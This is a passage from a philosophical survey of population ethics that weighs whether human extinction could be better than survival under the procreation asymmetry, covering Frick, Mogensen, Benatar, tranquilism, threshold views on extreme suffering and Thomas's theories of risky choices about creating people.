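Broome's argument depends on combining the verdicts on different pairs of options, which we can't do on Frick's view because each verdict holds only for its own set of options. Afryea's loss then makes (4, 4) worse than (5, –), as most people would expect.

Mogensen answers that these outcomes could come about naturally, without anyone having options to choose from, and Broome's argument would still apply. It would be strange if (4, 4) were worse than (5, –) only when somebody chose it. Frick's own explanation, that everyone in (4, 4) is worse off than everyone in (5, –), is true whether or not anybody chose the outcome.

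This is a good answer to the part of Frick's view that appeals to injustice, since nobody acts unjustly when an outcome just happens. A defender could reply that any outcomes being compared form a set, even if nobody is choosing between them. The defender would then need a different explanation of why (5, 1) gets worse when (4, 4) is added to the set. This reply would also create a problem for anyone who wants to resist Holtug. The argument about Csaba combines verdicts on different pairs just as Broome's does, so a view that blocks greedy neutrality also rules out Mogensen's most direct argument that extinction is not better.

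It may be easier to fall back on the claim about duty. One can accept that claim and still say that deflecting the asteroid has a much better outcome. Mogensen's tables don't count against the claim, because they concern only which outcomes are better.

### Is humanity worth preserving for its own sake?

Holders of the asymmetry can't say that survival is good because it allows more happy lives, but many of them would still like to say that humanity's early extinction would be terrible. Frick is one of them, and in his 2014 dissertation he looks for an explanation that doesn't depend on the number of happy lives.

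Self-interest explains only part of people's concern about extinction. People don't want to belong to the last generation, and Samuel Scheffler argues that many present projects, such as cancer research, would lose much of their point if nobody came after us. But these concerns fade after a few generations, yet people also support efforts to detect asteroids that may not arrive for thousands of years. Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make everyone alive sterile but so happy that they wouldn't mind. He thought it would still be wrong to let humanity end this way, and Frick says many people share that intuition.

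Another suggestion is that extinction would cut humanity's story short, much as an early death cuts short a person's life. Frick rejects this, arguing that humanity isn't a large person with a childhood, interests or projects of its own, and so loses nothing by coming to an end.

Frick's own explanation is that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not merely because it is useful to anyone. People often think this about languages, cultures and species, and they spend millions to preserve rare plants with no known scientific or aesthetic value. Frick argues that part of valuing such a thing is caring whether it survives. Humanity has capacities for art, science, language and moral thought that nothing else we know of has, so he concludes that each generation has a moral reason to help it survive.

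James Lenman objected that if humanity's special traits were a reason to want more generations, they would also be a reason to want more people in each generation. Nobody thinks it important for the world to contain as many white rhinos as possible at one time, so he asks why it should matter how long the species lasts. Frick replies that Lenman treats final value as something to maximise. Somebody who cherishes Aboriginal culture wants it to continue, but needn't want it to have as many members as possible. People who value humanity also needn't regret that there were no humans among the dinosaurs. This reply seems right, and it suits the asymmetry well, because it gives people a reason to want humanity to continue but not a reason to want it to be large.

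It is less clear what has to continue. Frick imagines humans who lay eggs and die before the eggs hatch, so that each generation grows up knowing nothing of earlier ones. The species would survive, but much of what makes humanity valuable would be lost without parents, traditions or any sense of history. Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, takes this example as a sign of a wider confusion, in which many writers seem to build their reasons for valuing humanity into their definition of it and treat it almost as a corporate body separate from the people who belong to it.

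Frick also doesn't say how strong the reason for survival is. He accepts that it would be outweighed, or would disappear, if conditions became so bleak that future lives were not worth living. So final value could favour survival if the future is mostly good.

Mogensen doubts that it can do even that much. His main worry is again greed. If good future lives can cancel out benefits to people who already exist, they may also cancel out the value of preserving humanity. Others could reply that Frick is describing a reason for action, and that people can have a reason to preserve something even if preserving it doesn't make the outcome better. Frick can't easily give this reply himself, because on the theory in his dissertation, which of two outcomes is better depends on the reasons people would have for bringing about one rather than the other.

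Mogensen also questions whether humanity deserves this kind of loyalty. Frick's view resembles the conservatism of G. A. Cohen, who held that valuable things deserve preservation even when something better could replace them. But Cohen applied this only to things that are valuable on the whole, and not, for instance, to unjust social arrangements with a few attractive features. Humans are capable of great evil and of indifference to it. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust it would no longer be a "special tragedy" if humankind ended. Conservatives who also value other species have a further reason for doubt. According to Mogensen's sources, vertebrate extinction rates over the past 500 years are at least as high as those that produced the five great mass extinctions, and losses on the same scale could follow within as little as three centuries.

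Mogensen also suggests that if a future contained enough suffering for total utilitarians to prefer extinction, that would be strong evidence that humanity isn't valuable on the whole. This goes too far, because a species could have admirable capacities and still face misery it did nothing to cause, just as a good person can have a miserable life. Frick would agree, though, that in such a future the misery may matter more than the value of the species.

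### Achievement, and the last generation

Perfectionism could provide another reason for survival, but it could also support an earlier end. Perfectionists value excellence in art, science and other pursuits, apart from how happy it makes anyone. Parfit once argued that this view favours survival because the highest achievements would come in future centuries. Mogensen thinks it more plausible to judge a history by its average level of achievement than by its total or its highest point. He gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement overall if he had retired after *Apocalypse Now*. By that standard, a long, comfortable and mediocre future could make human history worse, even if everyone in it had a good life. Mogensen also draws on Thomas Hurka's idea that only the first climb of a mountain or proof of a theorem has full value. If the stock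 of possible achievements is limited, a long-lived humanity will eventually run short of new ones.

Hanage argues that the worst effects of extinction fall on the people living near the end. The reasons to prolong the species are therefore partial, meaning that they depend on how one is related to the generations at stake, and other generations may not share them. This account fits the asymmetry because it doesn't require uncreated happy lives to have value. But Holtug stipulated that the last inhabitants would be just as happy without children, which removes most of the harm Hanage describes. Hanage also allows that earlier extinction could sometimes be better on impartial grounds.

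These other values also bear on a common objection to the asymmetry, which is that extinction is clearly bad, so happy lives must add something. Knutsson reports a reply by the philosopher Christopher Meacham that examples like extinction bring in irrelevant intuitions about preserving species, cultures, traditions and knowledge. The reply is fair, because a person may be horrified by the end of humanity without thinking that each missing happy life is a loss. But it defends the asymmetry only against an appeal to intuition and does not solve the problem of greed.

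### Human extinction is not the end of all suffering

Holtug's argument covers only human lives, but human extinction would leave most sentient beings alive. Mogensen makes the same criticism of a famous argument by R. N. Smart against negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters. Smart imagined a weapon that could painlessly kill every human, and argued that negative utilitarians would have to welcome its use. But animals would go on suffering, so negative utilitarianism supports human extinction only with further assumptions about what would happen to them.

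The distinction matters in practice because an engineered pandemic would probably not spread to distantly related animals, since genetic distance makes it harder for pathogens to pass between species. The philosopher Toby Ord attributes a fifth of the total existential risk this century to such pandemics. One that killed everybody would prevent all future human misery but leave wild animals as they were, or perhaps more numerous in places people had occupied.

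The comparison between extinction and survival has to include every animal whose life would be different without humans. Todd May has argued that people torment so many animals, with so little prospect of stopping, that we should take seriously the idea that human extinction would be desirable. On an offsetting view, this suffering could make the total for survival negative even if nearly all human lives were good. But the total for extinction has to include the wild animals that would live in our place, and many of their lives may be bad too. Minds like ours could also outlast *Homo sapiens*. Mogensen imagines billions of emulated human minds running on computers after the last biological human has died, which few people would want to call extinction.

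In an interview recorded in December 2025 and published by Qureshi and Wiblin, Mogensen discussed seemingly attractive arguments that human extinction would be desirable and, separately, that the end of all sentient life would be. The end of all sentient life comes closest to what Holtug's argument supports, because only that would prevent every future bad life on Earth.

### The verdict depends on offsetting

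If good lives can offset bad ones, the asymmetry does not make extinction better merely because some future people will suffer. Extinction is better when the bad lives outweigh the good, counting animals and the effects on people alive now. When the good lives outweigh the bad, neither outcome is better, and greedy neutrality makes it hard for benefits to existing people or the value of humanity to change that. Most people will find this unbelievable in the asteroid case. Anyone who rejects it has to hold that which outcome is better depends on the available options, accept that good lives add some value, or treat the asymmetry as a claim only about duties.

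If good lives cannot offset bad ones, Holtug is nearly right. Only the losses to people who already exist, and whatever other value humanity's survival may have, can then outweigh future misery. Even the smallest future in Greaves and MacAskill's table contains 10^14 lives. If one in a thousand were bad, there would be a hundred billion bad lives, about twelve for every person now alive. Someone with a non-offsetting view could still prefer survival if those lives were only slightly bad and the loss to each living person were large. That preference becomes very hard to defend for the longer futures in the table, if the proportion of bad lives stays the same.

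## What changes if every moment of suffering counts, and not only whole bad lives?

So far, we have used the whole-life reading of the asymmetry, on which only lives that are bad overall count against a future. On the momentary reading, Amy's six months of suffering count too. Almost every life includes some suffering, so counting it all can matter far more than the proportion of bad lives.

Consider a population of 100 people.

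| | People | Happiness each | Suffering each | Lifetime welfare each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives | 99 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| Bad life | 1 | 10 | 60 | −50 |

On the whole-life reading, only the one life at −50 counts against this population, while on the momentary reading, 1,050 units of suffering do, with 990 in the good lives and 60 in the bad one. About 94% of the suffering that counts on the momentary reading is therefore in lives that people may be very glad to have.

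The readings also differ on which lives it would be best to prevent. Preventing seven of the good lives would remove 70 units of suffering, while preventing the bad life would remove 60. Someone who counts only units of suffering should therefore prefer to prevent the seven good lives, but on the whole-life reading preventing them achieves nothing.

The smallest future in Greaves and MacAskill's table has 10^14 lives. In the same proportions, it contains a trillion bad lives and 1.05 × 10^15 units of suffering. Suppose our descendants eliminate bad lives, so that all 10^14 people have 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. No objection to this future then remains on the whole-life reading, but on the momentary reading there are still 10^15 units of suffering, less than 5% below the original figure.

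If every moment of suffering counts, a future with no bad lives is worse than an empty one only if happiness cannot compensate for suffering even within one life. Someone could count every moment of suffering and still think that happiness in the same life cancels it, much as good lives cancel bad ones on an offsetting view.

### Why happiness might not compensate

The best-known view that includes this claim is negative utilitarianism. Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure", though he later disowned the theory that others found in his remarks. As a theory of value, negative utilitarianism ranks outcomes as worse the more total suffering they contain. Knutsson discusses it as a theory of action, which requires people to do whatever leaves the least suffering. Mogensen says that few contemporary philosophers take the view seriously, but he finds something compelling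 in the idea that people must respond to suffering in a way that they need not respond to a mere absence of pleasure.

Negative utilitarians still have to explain why happiness should count for nothing. In *Tranquilism*, Gloor (2017) draws on Buddhist and Epicurean ideas to argue that a moment of experience is as good as it can be for someone if and only if she has no craving to change it. A craving is a conscious need for the present experience to be different, such as a smoker's need for a cigarette or a walker's wish to be rid of a tight shoe. The scale of value therefore goes no higher than zero. Gloor places intense pleasure, deep absorption in a task, calm meditation, unconsciousness and never existing all at that point.

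Gloor supports this view with a thought experiment. You are lying half asleep in a comfortable bed at three in the morning. You could have two hours of the most intense pleasure of your life if you walked through the cold for a minute, but you would remember nothing afterwards. Gloor thinks it is perfectly fine to stay in bed. Many readers will agree, but this shows only that it is permissible to pass up pleasure, which somebody who thinks pleasure is good can also accept. He also cites pain asymbolia, a condition in which people report feeling pain but are not bothered by it. This suggests that the craving for pain to stop is what makes pain bad, but it isn't evidence about whether pleasure is good.

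An obvious objection is that some untroubled experiences seem better than others. Knutsson quotes the philosopher Tim O'Keefe, who imagines being warm, full and hydrated when somebody offers him a chocolate. He enjoys it greatly, so why isn't he experiencing more pleasure than before? Gloor considers a similar comparison between pizza and potatoes, and replies that someone wholly absorbed in eating potatoes, who wants nothing else, finds nothing wrong with the experience. That may be true, but people can be content and still be missing something better. Gloor concedes that a hedonist could accept most of his account of psychology and still judge that being very happy is better than being unconscious.

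Other views apply the same idea to preferences. Fehige (1998), in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, argues that a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good. He calls this antifrustrationism. Peter Singer once compared creating a preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger, which satisfying the preference merely cancels. On this view, a life with a thousand satisfied preferences and one frustrated preference is worse than no life, at least if preferences are all that matter. The view counts each frustration rather than each painful moment, since people can have preferences without being aware of them. Painlessly killing a happy person therefore matters, because it frustrates her wish to go on living, even if she never feels a craving.

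Teo Ajantaival groups these theories together in *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (2023). A minimalist view has no independent goods, so a life can be made better only by removing or preventing something bad. A list of objective goods can also be minimalist. Autonomy, for instance, might matter only because lacking it is bad, so that full autonomy brings people up to an untroubled level and no higher. Nearly every life falls short by some minimalist standard and so counts against the future that contains it.

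### Benatar's argument that existence is always a harm

David Benatar reaches much the same verdict without denying that happiness is good for the people who have it. He compares each life with never existing. Suppose Csaba would have one blissful period with a welfare of 5 and one mildly painful period with a welfare of −1. Benatar thinks that if Csaba never exists, the absence of his pain is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it, while the absence of his bliss is not bad, because nobody misses it. So existing would be worse for Csaba in one way and better in none. Benatar concludes that coming into existence would harm him overall, and that it would be better if there were no more conscious life.

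Mogensen replies that Benatar, like Holtug, assumes that a bad thing and a neutral thing must add up to a bad thing. He shows why Benatar should give up the assumption.

| Csaba's life | First period | Second period |
|---|---|---|
| Never exists | – | – |
| Mild pleasure throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Bliss, then mild pain | 5 | −1 |

Benatar accepts that a life with no suffering, such as (1, 1), is no worse for Csaba than never existing. But (5, −1) seems better for him than (1, 1), since the extra happiness more than makes up for a little pain. So (5, −1) can't be worse than never existing either. To avoid this conclusion, Benatar would have to deny that suffering at one time for the sake of greater happiness at another can ever be better for somebody.

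This is a good answer to Benatar, whose argument was supposed to work without that denial, but it won't persuade a tranquilist. On the tranquilist's view, if Csaba has no cravings in (1, 1), his life is already perfect, and (5, −1) is worse.

### Trade-offs within a life, and the pinprick

Most people think they make such trades all the time. Minimalists can explain many of them without supposing that happiness compensates for anything. A visit to the dentist, for example, prevents worse pain later. Minimalists have more trouble explaining why someone perfectly content at home might accept sore legs for the joy of a day in the mountains. Gloor could reply that the walk serves one of her goals, since he allows that goals may matter apart from experiences. He says, for example, that winning a championship after a lifetime of training would lose much of its appeal if the memories of training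 were fake. But if achieving a goal can make pain worth enduring, a life with some pain in it can be good overall. An antifrustrationist avoids this concession by saying that the walker already wanted to go, so going spares her a frustration. That explains why she should go, but it also implies that she would have been at least as well off if she had never wanted to.

Ajantaival's strongest example is a "rollercoaster life" with long periods of unbearable agony and a great many pleasures. If enough pleasure always compensates for suffering, some life of this kind must be better than an untroubled one. Many people will find that hard to accept. But the example is persuasive because the agony is unbearable, so it gives no reason to think that a lifetime of joy cannot make up for a minor pain such as a stubbed toe.

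The momentary reading is weakest when the suffering is trivial, like a stubbed toe. If happiness never compensates for suffering, it would be better for a paradise of trillions of blissful people, in which one person will someday feel a pinprick, never to exist. Gloor accepts that, as far as well-being goes, an empty world is better than one with many happy beings and a few suffering ones. He adds that the goals of people who already exist can override this judgement, but he thinks those goals have less bearing on whether to create new people, which is where the asymmetry applies.

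The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that if the right act is always the one that minimises suffering, it would be right to kill everyone in the paradise painlessly to prevent the pinprick. Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own moral theory in 1955, three years before R. N. Smart described his weapon. Knutsson answers that traditional utilitarianism, which maximises happiness minus suffering, implies that it would be right to kill everyone in a paradise without causing any suffering and replace them with beings who would be slightly happier in total. He finds this more objectionable, because killing to prevent harm, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, generally seems easier to justify than killing to make room for more happiness.

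The comparison is fair, so traditional utilitarians can't use this objection to show that their own theory is better. Gustafsson (2022), in *Against negative utilitarianism*, agrees that many standard objections apply to both theories and looks for new ones that apply only to negative utilitarianism. Magnus Vinding argues in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"* that traditional utilitarianism faces matching cases that are worse. Häyry (2023), in *Exit Duty Generator*, instead revises negative utilitarianism, basing it on needs so that it won't imply a duty to end all sentient life.

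But people who reject both kinds of utilitarianism can conclude that both are wrong about killing. The comparison also doesn't defend the claim about the pinprick's effect on value, since the paradise would still be worse than nothing even if nobody were allowed to destroy it. Knutsson responds by denying that positive well-being exists. He reports that he mainly felt relief even at the supposed high points of his life, and he suspects that people who disagree with him may be choosing to label their experiences differently. Anyone who thinks some of their experiences have been positively good has little reason to agree with him.

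### Views on which only extreme suffering resists compensation

Someone can reject the pinprick verdict and still doubt that any amount of happiness could make up for torture. On a lexical threshold view, happiness can outweigh mild suffering, but no amount of it can outweigh suffering beyond a certain severity. In *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, Baumann (2020) contrasts views on which no amount of happiness can outweigh such severe suffering with moderate views on which enough happiness always can, though the amount may be very large.

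Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, derives a threshold view from premises that look fairly harmless.

1. Some number of tortured lives, say ten billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost worth living.
2. So one tortured life is also worse than any number of those slightly bad lives. If one tortured life were no worse than a million of them, ten billion tortured lives would be no worse than ten billion times a million of them, which contradicts step 1.
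3. However many excellent lives we add to a population, adding enough slightly bad lives as well makes the whole addition bad.
4. Now replace those slightly bad lives with one tortured life. By step 2 this is even worse. So no number of excellent lives can outweigh one tortured life.

The argument also assumes that we can rank any two populations, that "at least as good as" is transitive, and that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to the ranking.

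The conclusion is nothing new for someone with a non-offsetting view. It matters more to people who let good lives offset bad ones, because it gives them a reason to make an exception for the very worst lives. They can easily reply by rejecting the assumption that every pair of populations can be ranked, which they already deny. But Mogensen shows that a weaker conclusion follows even without that assumption: there is some number of tortured lives that no number of good lives can outweigh. If that number is ten billion, and there will be 10^28 future people, as one estimate he cites suggests, then one tortured life in every billion billion would be enough to reach it.

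Mogensen doesn't endorse the threshold view, but the alternatives are also hard to accept. Rejecting step 1 means accepting that enough lives that are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Rejecting step 3 means accepting that some lives are so good that they outweigh any number of slightly bad ones. He thinks this second option deserves more attention, since many farmed and wild animals may have lives that fall just short of being worth living. The best human lives could then outweigh theirs, however many animals there are.

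Supporters of thresholds often appeal to Ursula Le Guin's story about Omelas, a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Some citizens leave when they learn of this. Mogensen thinks readers sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child and they don't want to be complicit. He no longer has the same reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a distant country and its misery does nothing to produce the city's happiness, but the citizens could save the child only by destroying that happiness. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports that he keeps his intuition after a similar change to an older version of the story, so the case is weak evidence for either side.

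The standard objection is that suffering comes in degrees. *Against negative utilitarianism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of someone in boiling water. If we lower the temperature a little at a time, the pain eventually shrinks to a slight inconvenience. At some point, a tiny change must turn suffering that no happiness can outweigh into suffering that some happiness can. The post quotes a reply by Knutsson, who points to versions of the view on which each extra amount of happiness adds less value than the last. If the value of happiness can approach 100 but never reach it, happiness can outweigh suffering with a disvalue of 99 but not of 101, although the two are nearly equally bad. This makes the cut-off less mysterious. But if the limit applies to all the happiness in the world, enough pinpricks across a large population will exceed it too.

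Mogensen's threshold applies to lifetime welfare, so a week of torture in an otherwise wonderful life wouldn't cross it. If the threshold applied to single experiences instead, that week would count but the stubbed toes wouldn't. In the population of 100, the 990 units of suffering in the good lives wouldn't count either, provided none of it was extreme. This seems the most plausible form of the momentary reading, because it lets us accept what is persuasive about the rollercoaster life without condemning the paradise.

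### Which reading do the arguments for the asymmetry support?

Most of the usual arguments support the whole-life reading. Eve has no complaint about being created, and Amy's bad months hardly give her a complaint if she is glad to be alive. Roberts measures losses by a person's total well-being. Frick's standard for a new life is that it should be worth living, which a life with some pain can easily meet. Ajantaival goes beyond that standard in presenting Frick's theory as one about minimising violated interests, since a person's life can be worth living even if some of her interests go unmet.

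Pummer's account comes closer to the momentary reading, since any suffering in a life counts against creating it, but he too lets happiness in the same life justify the suffering. This fits the common thought that happiness can compensate for suffering when the same person has both, as Amy does, but not when one person suffers and another is happy, as with Zara and Albert.

The momentary reading does have the theoretical advantage of removing McMahan's puzzle about the two roles of happiness. If happiness never compensates for suffering, it has neither role, because it doesn't offset anything bad and gives no reason to create anyone. But few people who find the asymmetry attractive would accept that happiness never compensates for suffering just to get a tidier theory. They can value happiness in existing lives while denying that it is a reason to create new ones. In *Critique of MacAskill's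 "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"*, Vinding points out that on many views that support the asymmetry, the continued happiness of existing children makes a world better, but creating new interests and then satisfying them does not.

### Minds that live briefly, copy themselves or last for ages

What the whole-life reading implies depends on how experience is divided into lives. Suppose a computer produces 1,000 hours of conscious experience, 900 pleasant and 100 equally intense but painful. If one mind lives through all of them, it has a good life, and the whole-life reading gives no objection to creating it. If 1,000 minds live for an hour each, 100 of them have bad lives, and the reading gives an objection to creating those 100. On the momentary reading, the 100 painful hours count against creating the minds in both cases.

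Mogensen discusses a future, predicted by the economist Robin Hanson, in which the choice between counting moments and counting whole lives could matter a great deal. Its economy is made up of "ems", computer emulations of scanned human brains. Hanson expects most of their work to fall to "spurs", copies that exist for a few minutes or hours to do a single task. If each spur is a separate person, a spur whose only hour is unpleasant has a bad life, however happy the original mind may be. If the spur is instead an episode in the original's life, that mind's other experiences can make up for the unpleasant hour. Mogensen notes that personal identity becomes fuzzy here, so the whole-life reading may give no clear answer. Spurs who enjoy their brief existence and never suffer raise no objection on either reading. But Mogensen argues that they could make the future a moral catastrophe on a view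 that counts every life below some positive level of welfare against an outcome.

Many animals live only briefly. A cod may produce a million young, nearly all of which die before they can reproduce. If a fish's painful death outweighs the little pleasure it has had, its life is bad on the whole-life reading too, so the two readings largely agree about such animals.

The two readings also disagree when good lives multiply. Creating a million copies of one of the 99 fortunate people would add ten million units of suffering, which counts against creating them on the momentary reading but not on the whole-life reading, because none of their lives would be bad. The readings disagree most about very long-lived minds. A digital mind might live for a million years, spend a thousand of them in agony and still have a very good life overall. On the whole-life reading, those thousand years would give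 no reason against creating it, if the only alternative were to create nobody. This is much harder to accept than the same conclusion about Amy, and a threshold for extreme experiences would explain why.

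## How does the asymmetry judge risky choices about creating people?

Most of the examples so far assumed we know how each life would go. Parents don't know this about their child, and nobody knows it about people who may live in ten thousand years. The asymmetry by itself gives no guidance in these cases, because it covers only people who would certainly have good lives or certainly have bad ones. Thomas knew of no worked-out theory that combined the asymmetry with a plausible account of risk, so he set out to build one. His theories use the whole-life reading and concern what people ought to choose as far as welfare goes.

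### Minimising harm

The best-known earlier theory is the Harm Minimization View, which goes back to the philosopher Michael McDermott. It works in three steps.

1. For each person who would exist under an option, find the largest amount by which that person could have been better off under another available option. This is the harm to that person. Never existing counts as zero welfare.
2. Add up the harms to everyone who would exist under that option.
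3. Choose the option with the least total harm.

Suppose Eve's life would have a welfare of −1. Creating her does one unit of harm, and not creating her does none, so one ought not to create her. If her life would have a welfare of 1, neither option harms anyone, so both are permissible. The view therefore implies both halves of the asymmetry.

Extending the asymmetry to risky choices in the obvious way, by minimising expected harm (each possible harm weighted by its probability), leads to a problem. Thomas illustrates it with a coin that could, very rarely, land on its edge.

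| | Heads | Tails | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't create Eve | – | – | – |
| Create Eve | 100 | 100 | −1 |

If the chance of an edge is one in a billion, creating Eve does a billionth of a unit of expected harm and not creating her does none, so the rule forbids creating her. Raising the 100 to a million would make no difference. Since any child might have a bad life, the rule forbids having children.

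Some people have reached that conclusion by thinking about risk. Benatar compares having a child to Russian roulette with the gun pointed at the child. Magnusson (2022) replies in *On Risk-Based Arguments for Anti-natalism* that we normally judge a risk by how serious and how likely the harm is, and by what justifies taking the risk. The expected-harm rule leaves out the justification, which in Eve's case is a near-certain life at 100. An anti-natalist could use a point from Seana Shiffrin, whom Magnusson discusses. A surgeon may perform a dangerous operation to save an unconscious patient's life, but a benefit that prevents no harm seems to justify much less. That is a reason to give Eve's 100 units less weight, but hardly to ignore them when the risk is one in a billion.

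Another approach, which Meacham seems to have had in mind, is to calculate each person's expected welfare first and measure harm by that. This permits creating Eve in the coin case, but it has problems with outcomes in which she doesn't exist. If those outcomes count as zero, an act that leaves Eve only a tiny chance of existing harms her by nearly the whole value of the life she could have had, which comes close to implying a duty to create her. If we instead ignore those outcomes and consider only her welfare if she existed, a certain life at −10 counts as better for her than a tiny chance of a life at −11, although the tiny chance is surely preferable.

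Thomas starts instead from what he calls the Expectational Asymmetry, which extends both halves of the asymmetry to risky choices. One ought not to create people who would all have bad lives in expectation. Creating people who would all have good lives in expectation is permissible but not required. A life is good in expectation if its possible welfare levels, weighted by their probabilities, add up to more than zero.

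### From one person's risk to a whole population

Now suppose the outcomes are certain, and the choice is between creating nobody and creating Eve and Cain, each with welfare 10, and Abel, with welfare −1. The Harm Minimization View requires creating nobody, because creating all three would harm Abel and creating nobody would harm no one. Thomas prefers the Group-Level Asymmetry, which applies the same two rules to the average welfare of the extra people. The average here is about 6.3, so creating all three is permitted but not required.

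This is again the dispute about offsetting, and Thomas gives a new argument for one side. The argument involves three other people, whose welfare depends on which of three equally likely states is actual.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10 | 10 | −1 |
| Bea | 10 | −1 | 10 |
| Cat | −1 | 10 | 10 |

Each row describes someone with a two-in-three chance of a life at 10 and a one-in-three chance of a life at −1. If it would be permissible to create one person with those prospects, it seems permissible to create three. But each column has two people at 10 and one at −1, just like Eve, Cain and Abel, so it should also be permissible to create Eve, Cain and Abel.

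Three principles make this argument precise. Thomas calls them supervenience principles, meaning that each gives a condition under which two choices are alike in every way that matters.

- **Personwise supervenience.** Two choices are alike if they are the same from each person's point of view. For every combination of welfare levels that a person might get under the various options, the probability of that combination must be the same in both choices. (Non-existence counts as one of the levels.)
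- **Statewise supervenience.** Two choices are alike if, in each state, the same number of people face each combination of levels. It doesn't matter who they are.
- **Scale invariance.** Giving everyone in a choice the same number of exact duplicates, with the same prospects in every state, makes no difference.

Statewise supervenience implies that creating Eve, Cain and Abel is like creating Ann, Bea and Cat. Personwise supervenience lets us rearrange each row so that all three women get −1 in the same state. They are then duplicates, so scale invariance implies that the choice is like creating just one of them.

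Thomas proves that this works in all finite cases with rational probabilities. According to his Supervenience Theorem, if a theory satisfies the three principles, its verdicts in cases without uncertainty determine its verdicts in all other cases. Its verdicts in cases where only one person might exist also determine all the others. The verdicts depend only on the expected number of people who face each combination of welfare levels, as a share of everyone who might exist.

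Someone who maximises total welfare under certainty must therefore maximise expected total welfare under risk. Thomas gave a less obvious example in a 2019 talk: someone who maximises average welfare under certainty must, under risk, maximise expected total welfare divided by the expected number of people, which isn't the same as expected average welfare. And someone who minimises harm under certainty must minimise expected harm under risk. So given the principles, if parents take similar risks, nobody can accept ordinary procreation and still forbid creating Eve, Cain and Abel because of Abel.

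That is a serious problem for non-offsetting views. Their defenders could say that Abel is certain to have a bad life, while Ann merely might. But in real cases nobody knows which future people will have bad lives. Defenders would do better to reject one of the principles, and statewise supervenience is probably the most vulnerable. Suppose an agent can either create Eve at 1 if a coin lands heads or create Eve at 10 if it lands tails. Arguably, he ought to choose the 10 for Eve's sake. He would not have that reason if the person at 10 were somebody else, but statewise supervenience treats the two cases alike.

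Thomas replies, drawing on work by Mahtani, that an agent may be unsure which description fits which future person. Just describing the same people differently can then turn one case into the other. He admits that this move looks suspicious, but anyone who rejects it has to explain which descriptions are the right ones, and there is no easy way to do that.

### Can good lives justify a cost to existing people?

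Suppose that Adam exists whatever happens, and that creating Eve and Cain would make him slightly worse off.

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam alone | 10 | – | – |
| Two people added | 9 | 9 | 9 |

On a hard version of the asymmetry, one ought to leave Adam alone, because extra good lives can't justify any cost to people who will exist whatever one chooses. On a soft version, either choice is permissible. A typical soft theory allows people to impose such costs as long as total welfare doesn't fall.

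Many philosophers prefer the hard version. In Roberts's example, one can either feed a starving child or create an extra happy one, and it seems clear that one ought to feed the starving child. Thomas finds this somewhat persuasive but doesn't take sides. He finds it puzzling that the good lives of Eve and Cain could justify creating Abel but not taking one unit from Adam.

He also uses the three principles to turn the case into a choice about one person. Eve could either have a one-in-three chance of existing at 10, and otherwise never exist, or be certain to exist at 9. A hard theory requires giving her only the one-in-three chance. Roberts thinks either act is permissible in a case like this, so she can't accept all three principles and also hold that Adam's loss determines the right choice in the original case.

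The theories also differ on the non-identity problem. Wide theories require creating a person at welfare level 10 rather than a different person at level 1, while narrow theories permit either. Thomas is not sure that the wide answer is always right. He adapts an idea from the philosopher David Boonin and imagines that the creature at level 1 is a horse with a good life for a horse. Choosing to create the horse rather than a better-off human doesn't seem objectionable.

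### Four theories

Combining these options gives four theories. Each has a formula for R(x/y), the strength of the reasons to choose x over y when they are the only options available. One ought to choose x if R is positive and y if R is negative. If R is zero, either is permissible.

The formulas use five quantities. For the last two, x is the option with at least as many people.

- **N** is the total welfare in x of the people who exist in both options, minus their total welfare in y.
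- **B** is the total welfare of the people with bad lives who exist only in x, minus that of the people with bad lives who exist only in y.
- **G** is the same difference for people with good lives.
- **S** compares equal numbers of people who exist in only one of the options. If n people exist only in y, S is n times the amount by which the average welfare of the people found only in x exceeds the average welfare of those n people.
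- **E** is the total welfare of the excess people in x, counting each of them at the average for people who exist only in x. (Nobody in particular is an excess person; E depends only on how many there are.)

Offsetting a number by another of the opposite sign moves the first towards zero by the size of the second, but never past zero. For example, −1 offset by 20 is 0, and −30 offset by 20 is −10. If both numbers have the same sign, the first doesn't change.

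| Theory | R(x/y) |
|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | (N + B) offset by G |
| Narrow, hard | N + (B offset by G) |
| Wide, hard | N + S, plus E if E is negative |
| Wide, soft | N + S + E if E is negative; otherwise (N + S) offset by E |

In risky choices, the same formulas apply to expected totals and expected numbers. The average welfare in S and E becomes the expected total divided by the expected number of people.

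The three cases above show how the theories differ. Each number is the strength of the reasons for the act named at the top of its column.

| Theory | Create Eve, Cain and Abel (10, 10, −1) | Add Eve and Cain at a cost to Adam | Create a person at 10 rather than a different one at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, soft | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow, hard | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Wide, hard | 0 | −1 | 9 |
| Wide, soft | 0 | 0 | 9 |

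All four theories permit the mixed group. Both soft theories also permit any act that maximises expected total welfare, so Thomas describes them as permissive relatives of total utilitarianism.

### Choices that go round in a circle

The formulas compare two options at a time, which isn't always enough when there are three.

| | Adam | Eve | Cain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 100 | – | – |
| Equal | 105 | 105 | 105 |
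| Unequal | 95 | 125 | 125 |

On the narrow, hard theory, one ought to choose Equal over Alone, because Adam gains 5. One ought to choose Unequal over Equal, because the same three people gain 30 in total. But one ought to choose Alone over Unequal, because Adam would otherwise lose 5 and the good lives of Eve and Cain can't justify that. So whichever option one chooses, one ought to have chosen another.

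Elections can produce similar circles, in which a majority prefers each candidate to the next. Thomas borrows the beatpath method, which Schulze developed for elections. A path moves from option to option, each time to one that we ought to choose over the last, and it is only as strong as its weakest step. Option A beats option B if the strongest path from B to A is stronger than any path from A to B. An option is permissible if no other option beats it.

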